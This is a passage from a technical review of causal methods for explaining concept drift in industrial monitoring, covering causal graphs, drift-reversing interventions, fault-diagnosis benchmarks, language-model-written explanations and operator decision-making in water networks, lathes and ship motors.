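| All readings | 18 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Low flow has become much more common overall. But an open valve gives low flow 10% of the time in both periods, and a half-closed valve gives it 90% of the time in both. Flow therefore responds to the valve as it did before, and low flow is more common only because the valve is half closed more often.

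Feature importance can come close to this answer, because a good classifier gains nothing from the flow when the valve position is also an input. But it can give weight to a variable that has not changed, as it did with time of day in the earlier example, and it does not show which variables affect which others.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. In the example, arrows run from valve to flow and from flow to pressure. The standard theory requires a graph without loops.

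Each variable also has a mechanism, which is its distribution given the values of its parents. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the distribution of a complete reading:

$$P(X) = \prod_f P(X_f \mid X_{\text{pa}(f)}),$$

where $\text{pa}(f)$ stands for the parents of variable $f$. This formula alone does not make the arrows causal, because any distribution can take this form with the variables in any order.

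Causal arrows also have to predict what happens when somebody intervenes. The do-operator, written $\text{do}(X = x)$, means forcing the variable $X$ to take the value $x$. In the graph, we delete the arrows into $X$, since its usual causes no longer affect it, and keep the arrows from $X$ to other variables. A graph with its mechanisms is a causal model if its predictions match the results of every such intervention.

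In the table, the valve is half closed in 90 of the 200 readings (45%) and in 81 of the 92 readings with low flow (88%), so low flow is good evidence of a half-closed valve. But if an engineer reduces the flow by some other means, the valve does not move, and the chance that it is half closed stays at 45%.

### Time as a variable without causes

In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) add the time of observation to the graph as a node. They assume that nothing an operator does can affect the passage of time, so this node has no parents. Applying the do-operator to it therefore deletes no arrows, and setting the time gives the same result as observing it. $D_t$ is the distribution we would see if we could set the time to $t$, and drift exists when setting different times would give different distributions.

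The method also needs the graph to be faithful, meaning that whenever two variables are independent in the data, their independence follows from the graph's structure and not from two effects that happen to cancel out. In a faithful graph, the time node has children exactly when there is drift, and those children are the variables whose mechanisms changed. In the example, the valve is the only child of time. The arrow from time to the valve stands for whatever happened on that date, in this case the crew's new habit.

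### Reversing the drift

A drift-reversing intervention is an action on chosen variables that would restore the earlier distribution of the data. Let $F$ be the chosen variables, $R$ the remaining ones and $W$ the earlier time window. The operator draws values for $F$ from their distribution during $W$ and forces the variables to take them. This reverses the drift if, for all sets of values $A$ and $B$,

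$$\int_B P(X_R \in A \mid \text{do}(X_F = x))\, dP(X_F = x \mid T \in W) = P(X_R \in A,\, X_F \in B \mid \text{do}(T \in W)).$$

The left side is the result of the intervention and the right side is the earlier distribution. The full definition also requires that the result not depend on the actual date.

If the crew goes back to keeping the valve open 90% of the time, low flow will occur in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of readings, as it did before. Forcing the flow back to its old pattern would not reverse the drift, because the valve would still be half closed 80% of the time.

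Komnick and colleagues prove that every drift-reversing set must contain all the children of time, and that the children together with all their ancestors are always enough. Acting on this larger set, which they call the full intervention, can be impractical. In their example, a sprinkler runs on a timer and switches off when it rains. In the evening the street is dry because it isn't raining and the timer has turned the sprinkler off. The obvious remedy is to turn the sprinkler on, but the full intervention also requires acting on the weather.

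Suppose that it rains 30% of the time and that during the day the sprinkler runs whenever it is dry, which is the other 70%. If somebody runs it for a random 70% of the evening without looking at the weather, it will run in the rain 21% of the time, and the street will get no water for another 21%. Neither happens during the day. Somebody would have to control the rain too in order to restore the daytime pattern with values chosen in advance.

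The conditional intervention acts only on the children of time and lets their values depend on their other parents. In the sprinkler example, it turns the sprinkler on when it is dry and off when it rains. Komnick and colleagues prove that the children of time are the smallest set of variables whose mechanisms need to change to recover the distribution of any earlier window. For a pump that responds to demand, the conditional intervention would restore the pump's old response, while the full intervention would also require control over demand.

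Neither version measures how much each variable contributed to the drift. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses a method by Budhathoki and colleagues that does. Given a graph, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting change among the variables. In the table, it would attribute all 56 points of the rise in low flow to the valve and none to the flow's own mechanism.

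### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. Add the time of observation to each reading as an extra variable.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm, which estimates a causal graph from data.
3. Find the children of the time node.
4. Find the other parents of those children.
5. Find all the ancestors of the children, leaving out time.
6. Report the children and their other parents for the conditional intervention, and the children and all their ancestors for the full one.

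Komnick and colleagues use the PC algorithm, a classical discovery method. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given the values of certain other variables. In the example, it would delete the link between time and flow because they are independent given the valve position.

The algorithm then determines the directions of the arrows, as far as the data allow. The table alone is consistent with a chain from time to valve to flow and with the reverse chain. But time has no causes, so the arrow between time and valve must point to the valve. The arrow between valve and flow must then point to the flow, because if both arrows pointed to the valve, time and flow would normally be dependent given the valve's position.

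### Experiments on census and student data

Komnick and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data based on two public datasets, one of US census records and one on Portuguese school students, each with a causal graph from earlier work. They estimated the mechanisms from the real records, changed some of those mechanisms, and generated new records from before and after the change. The census streams had 13 variables and about 48,800 records, with an abrupt change after 25,000. The student streams had 31 variables and 5,000 records, with the change after 2,000. They ran each scenario ten times.

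| Scenario | Simulated change | Variables linked to time |
|---|---|---|
| Women in STEM | Women become more likely to work in science and technology | Occupation, in 9 of 10 runs |
| Inflation | High monetary values become more likely | Capital gains, capital losses and income, all three in 8 of 10 runs |
| Support for girls | Female students join a support programme | School support, in 10 of 10 runs |
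| Support for boys | Male students join a support programme | Similar to the girls' scenario |

In the other two inflation runs, the algorithm missed only capital gains. It never linked time to an unrelated variable.

These results are surprisingly good given how poor the graphs were overall. On the original data without drift, the PC algorithm recovered 19 of the 38 arrows in the census graph, reversed 9 and missed 10. In the student graph it recovered only 8 of 26, reversed 16, missed 2 and added 3 that did not exist. Komnick and colleagues attribute this to too few records for so many variables.

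The method can tolerate such errors because identifying the children of the time node depends mostly on the links next to it. In the student graph, the algorithm found 24 of the 26 links if direction is ignored, but most of the directions were wrong. The full intervention is therefore probably much less reliable, because finding the ancestors requires correct directions further from the time node.

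The conditions were also favourable because the records came from known graphs without loops or hidden causes, so most of the method's assumptions were true by design. A pressure sensor that reports every 15 minutes would take 52 days to produce 5,000 readings, and those readings would be correlated. The experiments used no industrial data, and there seems to be no published test of interventions to reverse drift in a working plant.

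### Five kinds of drift by cause

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by the part of the causal graph that changes. The table applies these categories to the model that predicts sensor 4's pressure from the other pressures.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous drift | A variable with no causes in the graph | A hot summer raises the air temperature |
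| Endogenous drift | How a variable responds to its causes | Deposits narrow a pipe, so the same pump speed gives less flow |
| Target drift | How the predicted quantity responds to its causes | Sensor 4 ages |
| Confounder drift | A shared cause of an input and the predicted quantity | Demand rises across the district |
| Structural drift | The arrows themselves | Engineers connect two zones with a new main |

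They match exogenous drift with virtual drift and the other four with real drift. Confounder drift is the easiest to misread, because the relation between two variables can change in the data while every mechanism linking them stays the same. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases rises, the treatment may appear less effective than before even though its effect has not changed.

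To simulate these changes, the researchers use their generator, *CaDrift*. Each variable has a function, such as a small neural network, that calculates its value from its parents. Part of the random noise carries over from one reading to the next,

$$U_t = \rho U_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\rho$ sets how much carries over and $\varepsilon_t$ is new noise. The user introduces drift by changing the functions or the starting variables. To imitate an equipment failure, the program forces a variable to a random value whatever its causes are doing. This could make CaDrift useful for testing drift explanations, since the user knows exactly which mechanism changed and when.

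Barboza and colleagues tested whether each kind of drift leaves a recognisable pattern. They generated streams from three graphs, introduced a change every 2,000 samples, and tracked the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between old and new inputs, the change in the estimated relation between inputs and target, and a classifier's accuracy. Target drift was distinctive because it altered the relation but not the inputs.

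The researchers conclude that each kind of drift has a characteristic pattern, but their results do not seem to fully support this. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raised both distribution measures, and their effects on accuracy overlapped. Exogenous drift also appeared to alter the relation between inputs and target, although the mechanisms linking them had not changed. This may be because a simple model fits differently when the inputs move to a new range. They acknowledge that such patterns do not prove which mechanism changed, and that the assumptions needed to identify it hardly ever hold in practice.

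CaDrift can also be fitted to real data to generate extra training samples. In a test on electricity-market records, adding 10,000 synthetic samples raised one learner's accuracy on the next 500 real ones from 80.2% to 83.3%. When true labels arrived 100 samples late, adding the same number lowered another learner's accuracy on the next 100 real samples from 71.8% to 61.0%, probably because the generator was reproducing outdated relations.

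### Hidden causes

For the children of time to be a reliable guide to what needs repair, the data should include all the relevant causes and enough readings to find the children, and a single graph without loops should describe the whole system.

Water networks may not meet the first condition, because utilities rarely measure household demand and may not record the position of a hand-operated valve. If the table lacked the valve positions, the PC algorithm would find that time and flow are dependent and that no other variable explains the dependence. It would then make flow a child of time, and the operator would not learn about the valve.

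A leak is even harder to explain because no sensor records it directly. It lowers several pressures together, so the causal graph would probably have arrows from time to several sensors, and the explanation would be little better than a list of changed variables. Forcing those pressures back to their old values would meet the definition of a drift-reversing intervention, but the water would keep escaping. The new housing estate might produce almost the same graph, even though nobody would want to reverse that change.

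Even when the cause of drift is unrecorded, the explanation is still informative about the variables in the data. If flow has changed and its recorded causes have not, something unrecorded must be acting on it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) interprets such cases this way and gives the example of a failed data-processing job that outputs empty values. This inference could narrow the search to one part of the plant if that part has enough sensors. A faulty sensor is an easier case because it should be the only child of time, as long as no controller uses its readings.

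Engineers could also use a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes, such as FCI. But in *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery*, Mehling, Pieper and colleagues (2026) found that FCI and PC gave identical results on data from an industrial lathe.

### Feedback loops

Controllers create loops because they respond to the variables they control. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) gives the example of a controller that regulates a vessel's temperature by moving a coolant valve. If colder raw material enters, the controller moves the valve and the temperature hardly changes. The colder material still affects the temperature, but the data may show no dependence between the two, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

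Something similar could happen in the water district if a controller adjusts the pump to hold the pressure constant. A leak would then raise the pump speed and leave the pressure almost unchanged. The method might identify the pump as the source of the drift even though its controller is working as designed.

Giving each variable a separate node for each moment removes the loop. Pressure at one moment affects pump speed at the next, which affects pressure at the moment after that, so the loop becomes a chain. Ziletti builds simulated plants this way. But a controller may act every few milliseconds, while the pressure sensors report every 15 minutes, so the loop runs many times between two readings and the order of events is lost.

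In Ziletti's tests, switching on the controller had little effect on three of the better discovery methods. This is encouraging, although the tests did not include the controller's valve or the disturbance among the possible causes.

### Learning a graph from plant data

Mehling and colleagues provide causRCA, one of the few industrial datasets with a known causal graph. It contains 170 recordings of a lathe in normal production and 100 recordings of simulated faults, which they produced by connecting a digital twin of the machine to a real controller. Experts validated the causal graph, which has 104 arrows linking 92 variables and alarms.

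The PC algorithm did poorly on these data. Its F1 score for finding the right arrows was between 0.29 and 0.40 on three subsystems with 11 to 17 nodes, and 0.15 on the full machine. The researchers used default settings, so tuning might improve these scores.

Ziletti tested how well eight methods found the direct causes of a target, such as product quality, in 1,190 simulated plants. The PC algorithm's first choice was correct for 25% of plants, compared with 13% for a random choice. It often selected effects of the target because it ignored the order of events. PCMCI+, a related method that uses this order, was correct for 78%, but for only 41% when the simulation combined several difficulties.

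This suggests that PC was a poor choice for plant data, but it is unclear what should replace it. PCMCI, the predecessor of PCMCI+, scored 0.16 on the lathe's hydraulics, compared with PC's 0.40. In *CausalTrace* (2025), two other algorithms produced graphs with 20 and 15 arrows for the same eight variables from a prototype rocket assembly line.

Finding what changed may not require the whole causal graph, though. Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026) prove in *PRIM* that the changed mechanisms can be identified from the old and new distributions even when several graphs fit the data equally well. The proof assumes no hidden causes, no loops and a form of faithfulness. It also assumes that the distributions are known exactly, while a plant has only samples from them.

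Their results on the lathe faults show how much this matters. Each fault had an average of 196 normal and 123 abnormal samples, taken half a second apart. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the true causes appear near the top of a list of three.

| Method | How it works | Subsystems | Full machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | Looks for mechanisms that depend on whether the sample is normal or abnormal | 0.24 | 0.04 |
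| PRIM | Uses a neural network trained on simulated faults | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| BARO | Ranks variables by how far they deviate from normal | 0.75 | 0.09 |

RCD is the closest to Komnick's method, because its indicator for normal and abnormal samples works much like a time node with two values. It did worst in both tests. BARO, which uses no causal reasoning, did best on the subsystems. Mehling and colleagues created the faults by forcing sensor readings to false values, which may have helped BARO because such readings are likely to stand out.

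### One graph for the whole system

Komnick and colleagues acknowledge that a single graph may not describe all the data. The time node can handle some of these cases. For example, when a new main connects two zones, pressures in one begin to affect pressures in the other. The affected pressures become children of the time node, and this correctly marks where the change occurred.

Finding the cause of drift is harder when a plant switches repeatedly between products and a variable matters for only some of them. Ziletti simulated plants with two product grades in which each cause affected only one grade. Ranking variables by correlation put an effect of the target, rather than a cause, first in 4 of 10 plants, but the better causal methods still generally ranked a cause first. Komnick and colleagues suggest explaining different groups of data separately. A factory could split its records by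 product, but it would then have fewer readings for learning each causal graph.

### Starting from a known graph

Engineers know much of a plant's causal structure from pipe layouts, wiring diagrams and control programs, so they may be able to draw the causal graph instead of learning it from data. When Mehling and colleagues trained a standard classifier to diagnose faults in the lathe's probe system, it scored 0.80 using every variable in the machine and 0.97 using the variables they selected with the expert graph.

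*MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) compared methods for finding the causes of industrial faults, using the expert graph for the lathe. An extension of RCD that can use known causal structure ranked a true cause first in 93.6% of the lathe faults. This result can't be compared directly with RCD's scores above, because the measures differ and the methods in this study considered only variables that could have triggered the alarm. Even so, the difference suggests that a known graph helps a lot.

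Their own method looks for a small set of variables whose readings, if corrected, would make the alarm and the other cause-and-effect relations look normal again. It allows for both faults that affect only a recorded value, as with a broken sensor, and faults that spread physically through the plant. It ranked a true cause first for every lathe fault. Across five groups of tests, four of them entirely simulated, it identified the exact set of causes in 94.3% of events. This fell to 67.8% when the researchers removed the option of physical spread.

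The method made nine errors in identifying the exact set of causes. In seven of them, the equipment responded in ways absent from the normal training data, and the method found the true causes but added a neighbouring variable. This could be a problem under drift, because a new product or an unusual season may also produce responses absent from the training data.

Barboza and colleagues suggest adding data from deliberate interventions when observations alone cannot identify the cause. In the district, the operator could keep the valve fully open for a day. If the valve is the cause, low flow should fall to about 10% of readings. If it stays near 74%, the cause is probably elsewhere. This test is easy to run on a valve but may be too risky for equipment that customers or other processes depend on.

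## Whether explanations help operators decide

An operator who receives an alarm has to decide whether to act, often while other alarms are arriving. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better decision than the alarm alone would.

### What an operator needs to know

In the water district, a useful message might read: "Since about 2 am on Tuesday, night pressure has been 0.6 metres below normal at sensor 2 and 0.4 metres below normal at sensor 3. The most likely cause is a leak near sensor 2 (70%), followed by a new large customer (20%). Check the list of new connections, then send a crew with acoustic equipment."

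No published method seems to produce all of this. Existing methods describe the data fairly well but do much less to help operators identify causes or choose actions.

| Operator's question | What existing methods provide |
|---|---|
| What changed? | A list of sensors, a few rules or a pair of contrasting readings |
| Where? | A sensor near the problem, on average about five pipes from the leak in the best L-Town result |
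| Since when? | An estimated date, often late, and of little use for slow drift |
| How sure is the system? | A p-value or probability for the drift, but rarely for its cause |
| What are the likely causes? | A choice from a fixed list, or a causal graph if the data include the cause |
| What can I do? | Very little, apart from drift-reversing interventions that nobody has tested in a plant |

The 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues covers most of these questions but leaves out the last one, as well as how certain the identified cause is. A method that ranks sensors by importance always puts one first, even after a false alarm, so without some measure of confidence the ranking could make a false alarm look like a real event.

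Lists of important features may also be the wrong form of explanation. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor and support factory workers, calls them "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". Its example is a fatigue monitor that identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A supervisor who knows this still has to work out whether someone needs a break. The survey attributes this to the lack of an established way to turn a model's output into instructions for a particular job.

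### Explanation as a safety measure

The argument that explanations make a plant safer has three premises:

1. The right action depends on what caused the change.
2. The explanation conveys the cause correctly.
3. The operator understands the explanation and uses it in time.

The right response to a change in the data usually depends on its cause. A leak needs a repair crew, a faulty sensor needs a technician, and a new housing estate needs neither. But if pressure is rising towards a level that could burst a pipe, the operator should lower it first and look for the cause afterwards. An explanation also makes no difference if the operator would have chosen the same action without it.

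### Stop or continue

Suppose missing a fault costs 1,000,000, while stopping the plant costs 50,000 and always prevents the damage. After an alarm, the operator thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault. Continuing would cost 200,000 on average, so it is better to stop.

An explanation then attributes the alarm to a change of product. If the explanation is correct, the chance of a fault falls to 2%, and continuing costs 20,000 on average, 30,000 less than stopping.

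If the explanation is wrong and the chance is still 20%, the operator continues at an average cost of 200,000 when stopping would have cost 50,000. The mistake costs 150,000 on average, five times what a correct explanation saves. Reassuring explanations therefore have to be right more than five times in six to be worth following.

An explanation that wrongly attributes the change to a fault, when the cause is a new product, does less harm here than the opposite error, because the operator would have stopped the plant anyway.

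If a fault costs 1,000,000 and stopping costs 50,000, the operator should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. An explanation that lowers the operator's estimate of that chance from 20% to 10% may be accurate and interesting, but it doesn't change the decision to stop.

In this example, good explanations save money without making the plant safer. Suppose there are 200 alarms and 40 of them come from faults. The explanations are reassuring for 150 alarms, including three faults, and the other 50 include the remaining 37 faults. Stopping the plant for every alarm costs 10,000,000 and misses no faults. Stopping only for the 50 alarms without a reassuring explanation costs 2,500,000 for the stops and 3,000,000 for the three missed faults. The total is 5,500,000, which saves the plant 4,500,000.

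An explanation improves safety directly when it prompts an action that the operator would not otherwise have taken. If the estimated chance of a fault is initially 3%, continuing costs 30,000 on average and is the better choice. An explanation that correctly raises the estimate to 30% would change that decision and might prevent an accident.

Operators can often inspect the equipment before deciding whether to stop it. Suppose an inspection costs 5,000 and always finds the fault. At a 20% chance of a fault, inspecting first and stopping only if there is a fault costs 5,000 + 0.2 × 50,000 = 15,000 on average, compared with 20,000 for continuing after a correct reassuring explanation. If there is time to inspect, an explanation may be most useful for showing operators where to look.

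### Event fingerprints for water networks

The second premise requires the explanation to convey the cause correctly. Artelt and colleagues designed the leak and sensor-fault classifier described earlier with this aim. Their method, counterfactual event fingerprints, gives the operator one counterfactual for the alarm and another for the diagnosis.

The system predicts each sensor's reading from the other sensors and raises an alarm if any prediction is too far off. It then searches recordings from a fault-free period for the readings that are most similar to the current ones but would not have caused an alarm. The difference between the two sets of readings is the detection fingerprint.

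Suppose sensor 4 in the example district suddenly reads 3 metres too low. The fingerprint would be roughly +3 metres at sensor 4 and close to zero elsewhere. A leak near sensor 2 might instead produce a fingerprint of +0.6 metres at sensor 2, +0.4 at sensor 3 and +0.2 at sensor 1. An operator can see this difference on a map of the network.

A decision tree uses the fingerprint to classify the event as a leak or a sensor fault. The system then looks for the most similar stored fingerprint with the opposite diagnosis. The isolation fingerprint is the difference between the two. In the leak example, it might be −0.4 metres at sensor 3 and −0.2 metres at sensor 1, because a deviation at sensor 2 alone would look like a sensor fault. The operator can then check whether the readings at sensors 1 and 3 have fallen.

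Artelt and colleagues evaluated the method on two simulated networks, Hanoi and L-Town. The simplified Hanoi model had four pressure sensors and one flow sensor. Each of the 256 scenarios lasted three months and contained either one leak or one sensor fault. For L-Town, they trained the classifier on a simplified model of the network and tested it on a version with different demand and some closed valves, because a utility's model never matches its real network exactly. The table compares decision trees that used fingerprints with those that used the raw prediction errors.

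| F1 score | With fingerprints | With raw errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi, sensor faults | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| L-Town, leaks | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| L-Town, small leaks | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Fingerprints clearly helped the decision trees. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the diagnosis of the most similar known cases, did almost equally well on L-Town with either input. The researchers suspect it had memorised the cases instead of learning a general rule.

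The classification scores also leave out the detection step, which was weaker. On L-Town, the reported shares of true and false alarms in scenarios with small leaks were 0.58 and 0.42. These add up to one, so probably 42% of the alarms were false. The system would still produce a fingerprint for each false alarm and classify it as a leak or a sensor fault. The average delay in detecting small leaks was 3,090, apparently in time steps. At the five-minute interval in one of the paper's plots, that would be nearly 11 days.

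The system also calculates a separate fingerprint for each time step at which it raises an alarm. With readings every 15 minutes, a leak that kept the alarm on all day would produce 96 fingerprints. Artelt and colleagues suggest combining fingerprints over time to reduce the amount of information. No operators took part in the evaluation, and the researchers call a test with users an essential next step.

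### Explanations of models that have drifted

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how a model reached its output. Even a faithful explanation can give an operator the wrong cause, because the model may be wrong. Two studies from 2026 examined what happens to explanations when the data drift. Neither used industrial data or tested the explanations on people.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an anomaly detector on the earliest 60% of a public dataset of card transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had drifted in each period, but tests detected no change in the relation between the features and fraud.

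To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced an explanation's five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. A large change means the detector relied on those features. For the original detector, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative drop of 9.1%. Its F1 for finding fraud fell proportionally more, from 0.27 to 0.20, which is low enough that many explanations faithfully describe how the detector reached a wrong decision.

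The drop in faithfulness may not be entirely due to the detector's age. A detector trained on the last period also scored lower there than on the first period, so the later transactions may be harder to explain with five features.

Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still applied after retraining. Replacing the features from an old explanation changed the retrained detector's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing those from a new explanation. This gap did not grow over the four periods. It would be sensible for plant engineers to generate new explanations whenever they retrain a model, although an old explanation would probably be better than none.

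Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compared two ways of finding a model's most important features. One, TreeSHAP, calculates Shapley values for individual predictions, which they averaged over the test data. The other trains a small decision tree to imitate the whole model. They applied both to models trained on spending, credit, crime and artificial data, mostly after adding noise or rescaling the inputs.

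On the artificial data, noise lowered a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, but TreeSHAP still ranked the same five features highest, in the same order. On records of criminal defendants, after strong drift in age and race, the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the group the researchers call protected and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not in TreeSHAP's top five before or after the drift. An unchanged list of important sensors is therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe to use.

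The small decision tree reacted more often, but it also reacted to harmless changes. In one test on the spending data, the model's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.87 while only two of the tree's five most important features remained the same. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 tests, all of which involved drift. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the system could cause alert fatigue and that they need more tests in which no alert is warranted.

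Model-based drift explanation is less prone to these problems because it trains a new classifier for each change, but the explanation can still go out of date if the plant keeps changing.

### Finding the layer, the actor and the mechanism

*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for systems in which people, AI and automatic controllers share control. It covers four of the operator's questions: when the drift began, which part of the system it affected, who or what was responsible, and how it happened.

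The benchmark contains 1,918 records of simulated household tasks, each with one artificial disturbance. A program might move an object that the agent needs, make the agent misidentify something, trap it in a loop, or lock the fridge halfway through the task. It could also hand control to a scripted "human". Because the program created each disturbance, it could label the cause exactly.

An early version of the test was far too easy because the records included a field that the program began filling in at the moment of the disturbance. A model with access to this field found the exact starting step 98% of the time, compared with 22% without it. Synthetic tests of drift explanation could easily contain similar clues.

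The best overall model was a recurrent neural network. Its F1, averaged over the possible answers, was 0.76 for the affected layer, 0.87 for the responsible actor and 0.51 for the mechanism. The mechanism was the hardest to identify, and it is probably what an operator most needs to know. A similar network had the smallest error in estimating the starting time, about four steps on average.

Three people checked a sample of the records and confirmed the labels in 98.1% of their verdicts. However, they only had to judge whether each proposed label fitted, which is easier than diagnosing a problem from scratch. Zuniga and colleagues say that only a study with people could show whether good scores on the benchmark predict how well operators diagnose faults.

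### Language models that write the explanation

The third premise is that the operator understands the explanation. A sentence in plain English is easier to read than a list of statistics, so researchers have begun using language models to write explanations.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) separates the diagnosis from the wording. The detectors from Klymenko's earlier study identify the cause or leave it undetermined. A language model then writes an explanation of two or three sentences. Software checks that the text states the same cause as the detectors, contains only numbers from the evidence and recommends a suitable check. If the text fails, the operator sees a standard template instead.

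Four language models produced 1,300 explanations of 260 synthetic incidents, and 1,296 passed the checks. The smallest model took about 0.2 seconds per explanation but quoted a measurement in only 14% of them. A typical one read, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process". The largest model quoted a measurement in 65% of its explanations and took about 15 seconds for each, which is fast enough for responding to a leak but perhaps not to an overheating reactor.

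In 26 of the 260 incidents, the detectors' decision did not match the true cause. Every accepted explanation of these incidents repeated the wrong decision, as the rules required. The overall accuracy of 90% meets the five-in-six rule in the decision example only if reassuring explanations are as accurate as the rest. Accuracy varies a lot by type of fault, and in the earlier study it was very low for slow sensor drift.

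Letting the language models make the diagnosis was worse. Given the detectors' evidence but not their decision, the models were right in 47% to 59% of incidents. The most accurate model corrected 9 of the 26 mismatches but disagreed with 89 of the 234 correct decisions. These were small models running on a single graphics card, so the figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

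*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports a related problem with stronger models. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. They were right in 65% of cases on their own and in 77% when they also saw the diagnosis of a specialist statistical model, which was right in 83% on its own.

The language models erred mostly by rejecting correct diagnoses from the specialist. In the 295 cases where only the specialist was right, they kept their wrong answer 140 times. In the 99 cases where only they were right, they switched to a wrong answer 15 times. When told to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically, they switched to a wrong answer 6 times instead of 15, but kept a wrong answer 161 times instead of 140. The main prompt had stated that the specialist's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have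 encouraged the models to discount it.

Language models can also suggest actions to operators if engineers supply those actions. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini turns a structured list of faults and responses into readable text. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or faults. This approach suits known faults but not new ones.

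None of these studies tested whether operators made better decisions. Klymenko rated 50 explanations himself and judged 46 faithful to the evidence, but he did not rate how useful they were.

### Evidence from control rooms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, ran one of the closest experiments with people. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each of the four groups had 23 people:

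- The first group worked without additional support.
- The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
- The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper.
- The fourth had both of these and an AI system that supported their decisions.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the hardest, a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field worker supposedly repaired the equipment. The researchers recorded reaction times, acknowledged alarms and the pages each person opened, and found that some of these measures helped predict whether the response would succeed.

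This design is a good starting point because it measures what people do under pressure. But it tests AI support as a whole, and no participant received an explanation of drift. The groups are also small. With 23 people in each, a standard test would miss a difference between success rates of 50% and 75% more than half the time. The participants were students with an average age of 25, and experienced operators may respond differently.

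*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar setup with three scenarios. In a questionnaire, participants reported how explainable, trustworthy and helpful they found the AI's suggestions, and how much extra work the suggestions caused. People can like an explanation that leads them to a worse decision, so these answers alone don't show whether explanations help operators decide.

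Research on AI advice in general gives some reason to worry about explanations. In Kim's summary of that research, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. If the same holds in control rooms, a wrong but reassuring explanation could be more dangerous than an alarm with no explanation.

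Too little trust is also a problem. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that building managers will switch off a system they do not trust, and that they need explanations because they are legally responsible for safety and comfort. This is plausible, but the paper presents no measurements to support it.

Alarm overload limits how much any explanation can help. The earlier L-Town example produced about 28 false alarms a day. An operator who spent ten minutes on each explanation would spend 4 hours and 40 minutes a day on false alarms. Explanations could reduce this work by grouping alarms that share a cause, but detailed text for every alarm would probably add to it. An operating company should therefore reduce false alarms before it adds explanations.

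Hinder and colleagues called for user studies in 2023, but no published study seems to have tested drift explanations with working operators since then. Artelt and colleagues, Zuniga and colleagues, and Klymenko all still list user tests as future work. Such a study could give some operators only the alarm and others the alarm with an explanation, and make some explanations wrong on purpose. It should record missed faults, unnecessary stops and decision time, because an explanation could improve one and worsen another.

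## Safety consequences of unexplained drift

When nobody works out what a change in the data means, harm can follow in at least four ways. In the water district, the chains of events might look like this:

1. A model fails silently. Engineers open a new main near sensor 2, which raises the pressure there by 0.5 metres, and nobody updates the leak-detection model. A pipe then cracks and the pressure falls by 0.5 metres, to exactly what the model predicts. There is no alarm, and the water keeps escaping.
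2. A healthy change causes a needless stop. The housing estate opens and the pressure falls. The model reports a burst, the operator shuts the main, and homes lose their water although no pipe has broken.
3. A model adapts to a fault. A leak develops, the software retrains on data from the leaking network, and the alarm stops.
4. A wrong explanation leads to a wrong action. The software blames sensor 2 for the low readings, so a technician adjusts the sensor until it agrees with the model. The leak continues, and the readings no longer show it.

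### Missed faults and false alarms on ships

The clearest figures for the first two chains come from ships. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) uses a total of 162 years of readings from 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Its model predicts a motor's winding temperature from the motor's power, speed, torque and cooling. A monitor raises an alarm when the actual temperature stays too far above the prediction.

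On several ships, maintenance work had changed the cooling, and in one example the motor windings then ran about 7 degrees cooler than predicted. A fault would have to heat these windings for about 11 minutes, at the study's heating rate of 0.62 degrees a minute, before they reached the predicted temperature.

The researchers added 1,000 simulated overheating faults to the real data. A monitor that did not correct for the change in cooling missed 68 of them, while two versions that corrected for it missed 30 each. The uncorrected monitor also typically gave 48 minutes' warning before the motor failed, instead of 56.

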